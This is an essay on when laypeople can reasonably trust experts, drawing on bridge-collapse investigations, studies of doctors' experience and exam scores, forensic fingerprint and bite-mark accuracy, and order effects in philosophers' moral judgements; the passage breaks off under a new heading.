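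The patient should not try to settle the medical question alone. Hardwig says patients should not read up on their problem and then diagnose themselves, and Huemer thinks it is often wise to get a second opinion but never plausible to diagnose yourself. Neither offers data on how patients who diagnose themselves fare, but it is hard to believe that a few days' reading would settle a question that divides specialists. Reading to ask better questions is more useful. The patient can take the surgeon's reasons to the other specialist and ask what is wrong with them, which leaves the medical judgement to people who can make it.

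Huemer's exception for personal decisions applies to part of the choice, because no specialist knows better than the patient how bad a year of recovery would be for them. His exception for biased experts probably does not apply. A surgeon who earns more by operating may be biased, but a patient who dreads surgery may be biased too. Consulting a third specialist with nothing to gain is a better way to deal with bias than self-diagnosis.

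Suppose the third specialist examines the scans without knowing what the others said, and is right 80 per cent of the time on cases where colleagues disagree. If this specialist recommends the operation, the patient should think it is probably the better treatment. But 80 per cent is less than 86, so the patient should still try the drugs first.

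## What trust in a bridge engineer rests on

The patient with the tumour can question both specialists and still does not know whom to believe. Yet drivers cross a bridge without hesitating, though they have never met its engineers, and almost everyone thinks this is reasonable. People often argue from this example that, since we already trust engineers whose calculations we cannot follow, we should be willing to trust other experts in the same way.

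That argument assumes that the driver's confidence comes from trusting an engineer. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes the trust as indirect. The driver relies on the bridge, and through it on its engineers and on companies, regulators and auditors. Nickel notes that after a bridge collapsed at Quebec in 1907, people lost trust in its consulting engineer and in engineers generally. After the more recent bridge collapse in Genoa, the public also seems to have lost trust in the company that ran the bridge and the government bodies that oversaw it.

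The driver's confidence rests on at least eight kinds of evidence. Some of it, such as a licence, is about the engineer, and some, such as an inspection, is about the bridge.

### Evidence about the engineer

To get a licence in the United States, an engineer typically needs an accredited degree, several years of supervised work and passes in two examinations. Some jobs require more. A firm that reviews complex concrete bridges for the state of Florida must employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience of designing such bridges. This requirement appears in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A licence is evidence that someone can do this kind of work, but not that they did it correctly on a particular bridge.

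Legal liability is evidence about an engineer's motives. Engineers who sign and seal plans take responsibility for them, and can lose their licence or money if the bridge falls down. This largely removes Goldman's worry about experts' interests, because the engineer and the driver both want the bridge to stay up. But liability doesn't prevent the mistakes that engineers make even when they are careful.

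### Evidence about the design

Engineers have tested their theories of how steel and concrete carry loads, both in laboratories and in thousands of bridges that are still standing. These tests support a method of calculation, but they don't show that a designer used it properly. They also give less support to the design of a bridge that is much longer than earlier ones or built differently.

Design codes add a margin for error. Under the method that American codes use, designers multiply the loads they expect by factors greater than one and multiply the calculated strength by a factor less than one. The reduced strength must still be at least as great as the increased load. Suppose the bridge's own weight will put 100 tonnes on a joint and traffic will add 40. With factors of 1.25 for weight, 1.75 for traffic and 0.9 for strength, the requirement is:

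*0.9 × strength ≥ 1.25 × 100 + 1.75 × 40 = 195 tonnes*

The joint therefore needs a calculated strength of about 217 tonnes, 55 per cent more than the 140 tonnes the designer expects it to carry. This margin covers slightly weak concrete, some overloaded lorries and small mistakes in the sums. It is not enough if the designer has calculated only half the real load, because the joint would then have to carry 280 tonnes.

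Independent review is the main protection against mistakes of that size. Florida requires a separate firm to review unusual bridges, and its manual calls for "a comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work". Reviewers must use different methods and software from the designer's so that they do not repeat the designer's mistakes.

### Evidence about the finished bridge

In a load test, engineers park heavy lorries on a bridge and measure how far it sags. This is the most direct evidence a driver could have, and it doesn't depend on the designer's calculations being right. But it shows only that the bridge could carry that load on that day.

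Inspectors look for damage that develops later. The American system of inspection dates from the collapse of the Silver Bridge, over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, which killed 46 people in December 1967. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) notes that the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968 required regular collection of bridge data. Inspectors now visit most American bridges every two years, according to ARTBA (2025), a road builders' trade association. Inspection under the new rules might not have saved the Silver Bridge, because it broke at a small crack inside a joint, which nobody could have seen without taking the joint apart.

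Inspection ratings are useful but far from perfect. Wirkijowski and Moon (2020), in *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data*, looked up the last official ratings given to 125 bridges in three states before water caused them to fail. The ratings cover scour, the washing away of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations. About 25 per cent of the failed bridges had been in the most stable class, but that class held about half of all the river bridges in those states, so its members failed less often than average. Bridges with foundations rated unstable made up 18 per cent of the failures and only about 10 per cent of the bridges. On these rough figures, a bridge rated unstable was between three and four times as likely to fail as one in the most stable class. Another 26 per cent of the failed bridges had never had a scour evaluation.

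The eighth support is that everyone can see when a bridge has fallen down. An engineer cannot explain away a collapse, and investigators can examine the wreckage. This is evidence about bridge building as a whole, not about a particular engineer or design.

### How often bridges collapse

The United States had 624,193 public road bridges in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026). Inspectors rated 6.7 per cent of them poor, down from 9.4 per cent in 2012.

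Although bridge engineers are known for learning from collapses, nobody has a complete count of them. Wirkijowski and Moon explain that the largest American record belongs to New York State's transport department, which sends the other states a questionnaire every four years. Answering is voluntary, and some states have reported no new failures when published studies described failures there. Italy had no archive of its collapses since 2000 until Paolini, Civera and colleagues (2025) compiled one, largely from newspapers and web searches, in *Dataset of bridge collapses in Italy spanning more than 25 years (2000–2025)*.

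The best estimates come from places with good records. Lee and Lee (2013), in *Bridge Failure Rate Analysis*, summarise American research that used one region's records and found that about one bridge in 4,700 failed each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from one in 6,900 to one in 2,700. At the central estimate, about 133 bridges would fail each year across the country. *Global Trends in Bridge Collapse Incidents in 2023* (2024) found only a little over 170 collapses in news reports worldwide, so journalists probably miss most of the small ones.

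Water is the main cause of bridge failures in both the United States and Italy. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers more than 500 failures, and *Bridge collapses in Italy across the 21st century* (D'Angelo, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) covers 246.

| Record | Due to water | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1989–2000 (Wardhana and Hadipriono) | 53% | Overload and collisions 20% |
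| United States, regional records (Lee and Lee) | 52% | Collisions 20%, overload 12%, deterioration 7% |
| Italy, 2000–2023 (D'Angelo and colleagues) | 80.5% | All human causes 16.3% |

Design errors cause a small share of bridge failures. In Wardhana and Hadipriono's data, design flaws and deterioration together caused about 9 per cent of failures, according to KPBS's *Study Answers Question of Why Bridges Collapse* (2007). If 133 bridges fail each year, as estimated, these two causes account for about 12 of them, or one bridge in 52,000 annually.

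The risk to a driver on a single crossing is much smaller still. Drivers make 4.9 billion trips a day across American bridges, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' Infrastructure Report Card (2025). At 133 failures a year, that is about one failure for every 13 billion trips. Many failures also kill no one. The 246 Italian collapses caused 70 deaths, so at least 176 of them were not fatal.

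These figures explain why drivers are right to be so confident. Their evidence is about bridges, and it includes the cars that safely crossed the one ahead a minute ago. Nobody could show by examining engineers that their judgements are wrong less than once in a billion times, and engineers are almost certainly wrong more often than that.

The research that Lee and Lee summarise found no period of construction whose bridges were more likely to fail than others, so it does not show that engineers have steadily made bridges safer. According to Wirkijowski and Moon, the same research found that changes to design codes and maintenance rules had done little to reduce the failure rate. These findings cast doubt on the idea that each collapse makes the next bridge safer. Part of the explanation may be that a rule about the strength of joints does not stop a river from washing away foundations or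 a ship from hitting a pier. Design failures were also so few to begin with that they could have become much rarer without noticeably changing the total.

### What the average means for one new design

If a new bridge is of a familiar type and its builders follow the usual rules, a reasonable first estimate of its chance of failing is one in 4,700 a year. According to the Infrastructure Report Card, a bridge built today will need to last 126 years at the current rate of replacement. If the annual risk stays the same, the chance that it fails within that time is about 2.6 per cent.

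The average failure rate is a much worse guide to an unusual design. Suppose one bridge in 1,000 is of a new type that is 100 times as likely to fail as the rest. These bridges would raise the overall failure rate by only about 10 per cent. An overall rate of one in 4,700 a year is therefore compatible with a rate of about one in 50 for the new type, and a driver who knew only the overall rate could not tell that the new type was more dangerous.

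A bridge's age matters too. The failed bridges that Wardhana and Hadipriono studied were 52.5 years old on average. Most bridges in use have already carried their own weight and years of traffic, which a badly designed bridge is unlikely to do. A new bridge has no such record, so the driver has to rely much more on the people who designed and checked it.

### Quebec, 1907

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with the longest cantilever span in the world. A cantilever bridge has arms that reach out from its piers towards the middle. Theodore Cooper, one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America, was the consulting engineer. According to Nickel, Cooper used this kind of construction on a larger scale than engineers had before, without enough testing. The designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet but did not properly recalculate the bridge's weight.

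A second engineer might have noticed this. When a Canadian government engineer proposed an outside check of the plans, Cooper objected and kept the final say. Cooper supervised the work from New York, and Nickel says he was out of touch with the engineers and workers at the site, who could see increasing signs of strain. An inspector eventually travelled to New York to show him the evidence. Cooper was alarmed and sent a telegram to say no more load should go on the bridge, but it did not reach the site in time. The bridge fell on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 workers.

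Cooper would have passed Goldman's tests for identifying an expert. He had an excellent reputation, a long record of successful work and no obvious reason to want a bad bridge. But his record was on smaller bridges, and the people around him treated his approval as a reason not to look for more evidence.

### Florida, 2018

A century later, Florida had rules meant to prevent this. Florida International University was building a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami, and FIGG Bridge Engineers designed it as a concrete truss with a single row of supports down the middle. The whole bridge would fall if one of these supports failed, but FIGG wrongly thought the design had a backup.

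The NTSB found that FIGG had made two serious mistakes about a joint at the north end. The force on the joint was nearly twice what the designers had calculated, and they had overestimated how much the joint could withstand. Some of FIGG's own computer models had produced reasonable figures for the force, but the designers did not always use them. Investigators tested the concrete and steel and found nothing wrong, and the builders had followed the plans closely.

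The independent review should have caught these mistakes. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but the state insisted on a separate firm. Louis Berger, an engineering company, offered to do it for $110,000 in ten weeks. After two competitors bid less, it agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven. Its engineer analysed the finished bridge as a whole, using different software from FIGG's, but did not check the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money. The firm still signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met the requirements.

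Louis Berger was not qualified to do this review. The state had rejected its application in 2013 because its engineers lacked the necessary experience, but a technical error had put the firm on the state's online list of qualified reviewers. FIGG did not ask for the letter needed to prove the qualification, and state officials did not check their own records. The state's list would have misled a layperson who looked up the firm's credentials, as Goldman and Anderson recommend.

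Cracks then appeared at the joint on 24 February 2018, as soon as the bridge had to support its own weight. This amounted to a load test, and the bridge was failing it. Over the next 19 days the cracks grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept. The university, the builder, the inspection firm and the state all knew about them, but FIGG's engineer repeatedly told them that the cracks were not a safety concern.

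On the morning of 15 March, FIGG presented a plan to tighten steel rods inside the member that met the cracked joint. This was a change to the design, and the NTSB concluded that another engineer should have reviewed it first. Tightening the rods pushed the joint harder in the direction it was already slipping. Nobody had closed the road, and that afternoon the bridge fell onto cars waiting at a red light, killing six people.

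The investigation led to a 2019 Florida law that requires the state to check the plans for anything that crosses its roads, whoever is paying. The NTSB also recommended that reviewers check every joint in bridges of this kind, and that engineers close both the bridge and the road beneath it when structural cracks first appear. US law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, so finding the cause is separate from deciding who should pay. These changes improve the rules, but it is too early to tell from collapse figures whether they have made bridges safer.

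### When the people checking also defer

In both disasters, people who could see that something was wrong waited for a more senior engineer to tell them what it meant. A system of checks is much less reliable when this happens.

Suppose designers make a dangerous mistake in one unusual bridge in 100. Reviewers catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, and engineers on site notice nine out of ten of the rest and close the road in time. If the checks are independent, one unusual bridge in 10,000 will fall on people.

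| What goes wrong with the checks | Dangerous collapses per 10,000 unusual bridges |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Half the mistakes are in joints, and reviewers do not check joints | 5.5 |
| The same, and engineers on site accept the designer's assurances | 55 |

The designers are equally good in all three rows. The risk becomes 55 times as high because the other engineers no longer check the work or no longer trust what they find. So the driver can safely defer only because other people in the system check the work and trust their own findings.

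The Florida collapse is also a problem for the replacement view. FIGG's engineer had considered the cracks, so a layperson who saw them would apparently have had to stop treating them as evidence of danger. A defender could reply that the other engineers on the project were not laypeople, and that the cracks kept growing after each assurance. The collapse is also only one case. Engineers must often be right when they say that a crack is harmless, and nobody investigates those bridges. But even a modest doubt about the engineer's judgement was a good enough reason to close the road for a few days, because a closure does far less harm than a collapse.

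### What the analogy supports

The driver relies mainly on a system that catches engineers' errors and has changed its rules after collapses. The judgement of any one engineer matters much less. "Trust it as you trust the engineer" is therefore a sound argument only about work that has most of these features:

1. The work resembles earlier work whose results people have seen. Quebec was too long, and the Florida bridge was an unusual type.
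2. Failures are obvious to outsiders, and somebody counts them along with the successes. Bridges do well on the first part and badly on the second.
3. There is a margin for error, so that small mistakes do no harm and one broken part does not bring down the rest.
4. Competent people who did not do the work check it by a different method, with enough time and money to look at the parts most likely to be wrong.
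5. Somebody watches the result in use and can stop it without the designer's permission. They also have to be willing to do so.
6. The people responsible lose something if they are careless.
7. After a failure, investigators find out why it happened and publish what they learn, and other people in the field have to act on it.

The two most important features are that failures are visible and that checks are independent. Nobody can tell whether the other safeguards work unless failures are visible, and without independent checks outsiders have to rely on one person's judgement, as at Quebec. Liability is probably the easiest to do without, since most engineers would not want to kill anyone even if no court could punish them.

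Anyone who says people should trust another profession, or an AI system, as they trust bridge engineers is claiming that it has most of these features. The features also have to work in practice. Florida had licensing, a design code, compulsory review and inspectors on site, but the reviewer had not checked the joints, and the drivers at the red light had no way of knowing that.

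## Whether training, licences and experience make experts more accurate

Drivers have the bridge as evidence of the engineer's skill, so they need not rely much on the engineer's licence. Patients and jurors often know only that the doctor or forensic scientist has a qualification and years of experience. This can be enough if Goldman is right that a few experts' good track records support trust in many others. He argues that people trained by proven experts will probably have similar knowledge and methods, and so be reliable too.

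The argument holds only if somebody has established that the teachers were accurate, not just respected, and if training passes that accuracy on. Goldman admits that how well training does this varies, because some experts teach better than others or certify their students more strictly. Small losses would add up. Suppose the founders of a field answer 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and each generation of students keeps nine-tenths of its teachers' advantage over guessing. The fifth generation of students would hold the same diploma but be right only about 77 per cent of the time.

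Both assumptions are factual, and researchers have tested them in several professions with very different results.

### Do doctors get better with experience?

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles, containing 62 evaluations, that compared doctors' age or years in practice with their knowledge or the quality of their care. In 32 evaluations, the more experienced doctors did worse on everything measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only two found any advantage for experience that lasted. Two others found that doctors improved at first and later declined. In one of these, doctors who had practised for six to 15 years gave the most appropriate care.

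All 12 evaluations that tested knowledge found that older doctors did worse. In a survey about heart attacks, for example, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. The older doctors may have learned exactly what they were taught, but researchers had since found that some of it was wrong.

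But a doctor can score badly on a test of new guidelines and still be good at keeping patients alive. Only seven of the evaluations measured what happened to patients. In the strongest, which covered 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks, deaths rose by 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated, though the margin of error just included no effect.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on deaths. It covers 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in the care of people in hospital. Hospitalists work in shifts, so which one a patient gets depends mostly on the day they fall ill. This makes it much less likely that older doctors had sicker patients. Within 30 days, 10.8 per cent of patients died when their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1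 per cent when their doctor was 60 or over. If the doctor's age caused the difference, that is one extra death for every 77 patients.

However, the difference disappeared among doctors who treated more than about 200 of these patients a year. Age may therefore do little harm to doctors who keep practising. But doctors were not randomly assigned their workloads, so the healthiest and most capable older doctors may be the ones who keep up a heavy workload. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors' cognitive skills, explains that several things change together as doctors age, so it is usually impossible to tell which one matters. Their memory may decline, their training becomes more distant, standards change, they see more patients and some of them specialise.

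Later research is much more favourable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed 63 evaluations published after Choudhry and colleagues finished their search.

| How quality of care changed with experience | Choudhry and colleagues, studies to 2004 | *Physicians' clinical experience*, studies from 2004 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 3% | 43% |
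| No association | 21% | 35% |
| Worse on some or all measures | 73% | 22% |
| Better at first, then worse | 3% | – |

The earlier review consisted mainly of studies of knowledge and adherence to guidelines, while the later one found its clearest benefit from experience in patient safety, particularly in surgery. Their differing results therefore don't show that older doctors improved in 2004. Both reviews also counted findings without considering how large the differences were.

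The latest review, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), again reports results for surgeons and other doctors separately. It covers 17 studies of 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, although the results for deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent. In non-surgical care, younger doctors' patients seemed to do better, but only three studies covered this. Heybati and colleagues rated none of the 17 studies as having a low risk of bias.

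The number of similar cases a doctor has handled may be a better guide than age. *The effect of surgeon volume on outcomes after total hip arthroplasty*, a meta-analysis, found that patients of surgeons who did few hip replacements had 1.8 times other patients' odds of dying within three months. But *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* found no meaningful difference in outcomes between clinicians with many nursing-home patients and those with few. Practice may help most at the beginning. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 trainee doctors in Japan on five written cases. Their answers improved rapidly over the first 100 to 200 patients they had treated, and much more slowly after that. A patient choosing a hip surgeon should therefore ask how many hips the surgeon replaces each year.

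### What exams and certificates predict

Goldman expects proven experts to be able to judge who else is competent. In American hospitals, senior doctors formally rate trainees at the end of residency, the years of supervised work after medical school. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared these ratings with the results of 455,120 hospital stays under 6,898 newly trained hospitalists. It found no sign that patients of highly rated doctors were less likely to die than patients of poorly rated ones. The study could have missed a small benefit, since its margin of error allowed for about 5 per cent fewer deaths within a week.

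Scores on the written certification exam did predict deaths. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8 per cent less likely to die within a week than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5 per cent of all patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly one death in 360 patients. This suggests that an exam with the same questions for everyone is a better way to identify good doctors than rating forms filled in by other doctors.

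Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, found something similar for the exams that doctors must pass to get an American licence. They analysed 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks, strokes, pneumonia and two other common conditions. Patients whose doctors scored one standard deviation higher, about the gap between an average doctor and one who just makes the top sixth, had 6 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. The researchers did the study for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an obvious interest in showing that the exams are useful, but Gray and colleagues' result makes this one easier to believe.

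The certificate itself was much less informative than the exam score. After allowing for exam scores and other differences, Abulela and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from having a doctor with specialist board certification. Patients of doctors who had graduated from foreign medical schools had 17 per cent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, so a patient who took an American diploma as a sign of better care would have been misled.

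These studies compare trained doctors with one another, and every doctor in the licensing study had passed the exams. The studies cannot show how much better a doctor is than someone with no medical training, though the gap is surely enormous, because hospitals do not let untrained people treat heart attacks. A licence may therefore be excellent evidence that a doctor knows more than the patient, but useless for choosing between two licensed doctors.

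### Clinicians and simple formulas

Psychologists have also compared trained people's predictions with those of statistical formulas. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies of clinicians. In one, university counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their files. The formula used only each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. In every study, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

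Later reviews have mostly supported this result. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the human judges were more accurate in eight. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies covered only mental-health practitioners. In its most rigorous comparisons, formulas were 13 per cent more accurate. Doctors diagnosing illness do better against formulas. A review of medical diagnosis found that formulas were rarely more accurate than doctors, and that the differences came mostly from how each balanced missed diagnoses against false alarms.

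A formula can beat an expert who is still much better than any layperson, so Meehl's findings don't prove that clinicians have no expertise. The formula is more accurate largely because it gives the same clue the same weight every time. A patient should ask for the result of a tested formula if one exists for their question. Otherwise, they need to know whether the clinician is more accurate than an untrained person.

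In some tasks, training, licences and experience do not seem to make experts more accurate. In 1959, Lewis Goldberg asked psychologists, trainees and hospital secretaries to look at patients' copies of simple drawings and say which patients had brain damage. All three groups were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. In 2009, Paul Spengler and colleagues pooled 75 studies of clinical judgement and found that experience improved accuracy by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. With that advantage, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53 per cent of the time. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose critique Goldman cites, argued that mental-health professionals' expertise is doubtful despite their impressive credentials.

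This casts doubt on the assumption that somebody established the teachers' accuracy. Even if a therapist perfectly taught students the method for reading those drawings, the students would only do as well as the secretaries.

### Fingerprints and bite marks

The clearest contrast in forensic science is between fingerprint examiners and bite-mark examiners, who looked equally qualified to a jury. Both had training, professional bodies and certificates, and American courts admitted evidence from both for decades.

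In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues published a test of 169 fingerprint examiners, carried out with the FBI. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints without knowing which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons where the prints were clear enough to use and came from different people. They wrongly ruled out a match far more often, in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger. Other examiners who compared the same pairs repeated none of the six false matches, so a second, independent examination would probably have caught them.

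The examiners in this study were volunteers who knew they were being tested. A study of examiners by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher rate of false matches, with 42 in 995 firm conclusions about prints from different people, or one in 24. Of these, 35 looked like clerical slips, and leaving them out brings the rate down to one in 137. But a false match can harm a defendant whether the examiner misread the print or ticked the wrong box.

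Untrained people do much worse than examiners. In another 2011 experiment, Jason Tangen and colleagues gave the same prints to 37 qualified examiners and 37 novices. Some pairs looked very similar but came from different people. The novices called 55 per cent of these a match, and the examiners fewer than 1 per cent. The experiment doesn't show how much of this difference comes from training and how much from the job attracting people who are unusually good at spotting visual differences, but a juror doesn't need to know that to decide whether examiners are more accurate than novices.

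Even experienced fingerprint examiners are open to suggestion. Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five such examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case years before. This time they described it as a notorious pair that the FBI had matched by mistake. Three examiners now said the prints came from different people, one could not decide and only one stuck to the original answer. The sample is very small, but the finding is a good reason to keep the details of a case from examiners.

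Bite-mark examiners are usually dentists who compare a mark on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. In a 2015 study, nearly 40 examiners certified by the field's own board looked at photographs from 100 cases. They first had to decide whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite, and all of them agreed in only four cases. Although the study measured agreement rather than accuracy, examiners who disagree that much cannot all be right. In 2016, a council of scientific advisers to the US president reviewed the few tests of whether examiners could identify the biter, and found false matches so common that it judged the method unreliable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, reported in 2023 that the field's basic premises lacked support. Nobody has shown that front teeth leave a pattern unique to one person, or that skin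 records the pattern accurately.

In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after an expert testified that Krone's teeth matched a bite on the victim. Krone spent ten years in prison, some of it on death row, until DNA evidence pointed to another man. The expert had excellent credentials, but other bite-mark examiners had awarded them, and the jurors had no way to tell whether those examiners were accurate. Goldman's argument does not apply here, because the field never had a founding group whose accuracy anyone had checked.

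### Philosophers and the order of questions

Accuracy is harder to test when people disagree about the right answers, as they do in ethics. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman got round this by looking for changes in judgement that no correct method would produce. They used stories in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by pulling a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. In another, the bystander has to push someone in front of it. Ordinary people who read about pushing first tend to judge pulling the switch more harshly than people who read about the switch first, even though the order has nothing to do with whether pulling the switch is wrong.

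In a 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas, in varying order, to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. The order changed the philosophers' answers by about as much as it changed everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, they asked some participants to wait and think about how else someone might describe the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were already familiar with the trolley problem, or were experts on the issue being tested, were no less affected.

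Order effects can be used to calculate a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answer. If 60 per cent of philosophers approve of an action when they see the cases in one order, and 40 per cent when they see them in the other, the answers of at least 20 per cent depend on the order. Each of these philosophers is wrong in one of the two orders, so at least 10 per cent of answers are wrong, averaged over both orders. The true figure could be much higher, since those whose answers stay the same can also be wrong.

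The experiments measured quick verdicts on short stories, so philosophers may still be much better at spotting a bad argument or thinking of an objection. But a hospital deciding whether to withdraw treatment would usually ask for a verdict. On this evidence, a doctorate in philosophy is not a good reason to prefer one person's verdict to another's.

### Regularity and feedback

Training works for fingerprints but not for bite marks. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expert judgement is good only under conditions that can be specified. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein gave the best-known version of this view in 2009. They also pointed out that financial analysts may be good judges of firms but poor judges of shares.

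Kahneman had spent decades studying mistakes, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions without being able to explain them. They agreed that an expert's intuition is a kind of recognition. A nurse in a ward for premature babies senses that an infant is ill because the infant resembles others who turned out to have an infection. This works only if the clues the expert sees are consistently linked to the outcome, and if the expert has had a long time to learn them with quick, clear feedback.

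Experts can get plenty of feedback and still be misled by it. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and didn't wash his hands between them. Anyone who looked only at his record would have thought him brilliant, but his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

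The two conditions fit most of the professions fairly well.

| Task | Are the clues regular? | Is there quick, clear feedback? | How trained people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Yes | Yes, for many complications | Usually better with practice |
| General hospital care | Mostly | Partly, since patients leave and may recover anyway | Age brings little benefit and perhaps some harm |
| Predicting how psychiatric patients will behave | Weakly | Rarely | Formulas do better, and experience helps slightly |
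| Comparing fingerprints | Yes | In training, but seldom in real cases | Far better than novices |
| Comparing bite marks | Probably not | Almost never | Often cannot agree on what they are seeing |
| Moral verdicts | Nobody knows | No | As open to order effects as anyone |

Fingerprint examiners can get feedback during training, though nobody tells them after a trial whether the match was right. A teacher can give trainees thousands of pairs of prints whose source is known, and this can apparently be enough if the real work looks the same. Bite-mark teachers could not easily do this, because few people will volunteer to be bitten hard enough to leave an injury like a murder victim's.

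Kahneman and Klein's conditions fit hospital doctors less well. A doctor who gives an outdated drug sees most patients recover and cannot tell that more would have survived on the new one. Clinical trials can detect that difference by comparing thousands of patients, so doctors who read the results benefit from feedback that none of them could collect alone. This would explain why a young doctor with a high exam score can be safer than an older, much more experienced one. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are also limited to judging when intuition can be trusted, and an expert who works from published evidence or a tested method does not have to depend on intuition.

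A layperson can often apply both conditions without knowing the subject. A juror, for example, could ask a bite-mark examiner how he finds out when he has made a mistake. Kahneman and Klein found that people feel much the same whether or not an intuition comes from skill, so the examiner's confidence is no substitute for an answer. But the conditions are easier to apply once the test results are known. In 1990, someone could have argued that teeth are as distinctive as fingerprints. It is safer to ask whether anyone has tested people with the expert's training on cases with known answers.

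### Is expert opinion weak evidence?

In a 2013 article, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi draws a much more sweeping conclusion from research like this, that arguments from expert opinion are weak. He says that an argument of the form "an expert says that p, therefore p" is strong only if the expert's saying so makes p significantly more likely to be true. He cites studies of professionals, including clinicians and political forecasters, whose judgements were hardly more accurate than those of novices or than chance, and often less accurate than a simple formula. In 2018 he added that experts suffer from much the same biases as novices, and that nobody can therefore defend these arguments by claiming that experts think more clearly.

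Markus Seidel replied that Mizrahi's argument undermines itself, because Mizrahi expects readers to accept findings about expertise on the word of psychologists, who are experts on the subject. Mizrahi answered that he was relying on the psychologists' evidence, not their say-so. This answer is only partly convincing, because a reader who has never seen the data and could not judge the statistics is mostly taking the psychologists' word for it.

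A more serious problem is that Mizrahi generalises from a biased sample. Psychologists study tasks on which they suspect experts do badly, because confirming that experts can do routine tasks, such as wiring a plug, would be of little interest. Many of the tasks in the studies he cites also involve predicting what people will do, which is hard for everybody. Such research can show that some experts are unreliable about some questions, but not how reliable experts usually are.

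Comparisons between experts and formulas aren't relevant here, for the reason given earlier about Meehl. Experts can also share a bias with novices and still be far more accurate. Dror's examiners changed their minds when someone told them a misleading story, yet Tangen's examiners made less than a fiftieth as many false matches as novices did.

The fingerprint figures also allow a direct test of Mizrahi's claim. In the FBI's study, examiners declared a match for about 61 per cent of the usable pairs from the same finger and 0.15 per cent of those from different people. A declared match is therefore about 400 times as likely if the prints have the same source. For a juror who started at 50 per cent, it would raise the probability of a common source above 99 per cent. The same calculation for a diagnosis of brain damage by one of Goldberg's psychologists gives a ratio of only about 2, which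 would raise the probability of brain damage from 50 per cent to 67.

Both are arguments from expert opinion, but one is about 200 times as strong as the other. Mizrahi is therefore wrong that such arguments are weak in general, but right that they are weak for a juror or patient who knows only that the speaker is an expert. That person cannot tell whether the opinion should multiply the odds by 400, double them or leave them unchanged.

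## What a record of past correct answers can show

A juror or patient who knows only that somebody is an expert could learn much more from a track record of how often the expert's past judgements turned out to be true. But checking those judgements often seems to take training that the layperson lacks.

Laypeople can sometimes verify expertise by checking whether a prediction comes true. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Anyone who sees the eclipse that day will have verified the astronomer's expertise, though they still won't be able to predict the next one.

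A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when a guess would be less likely to match it. Goldman points out that many experts answer questions with countless possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spaceship on the moon. Suppose a town sees an eclipse on one day in 1,000, and an astronomer correctly predicts the date of one. Someone who named a day at random would have one chance in 1,000 of being right, about the same as the chance of guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly in a row (one in 1,024). The correct date is therefore about as strong evidence as ten correct yes-or-no answers, provided that the astronomer did not also name hundreds of other days.

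### How long a flawless record has to be

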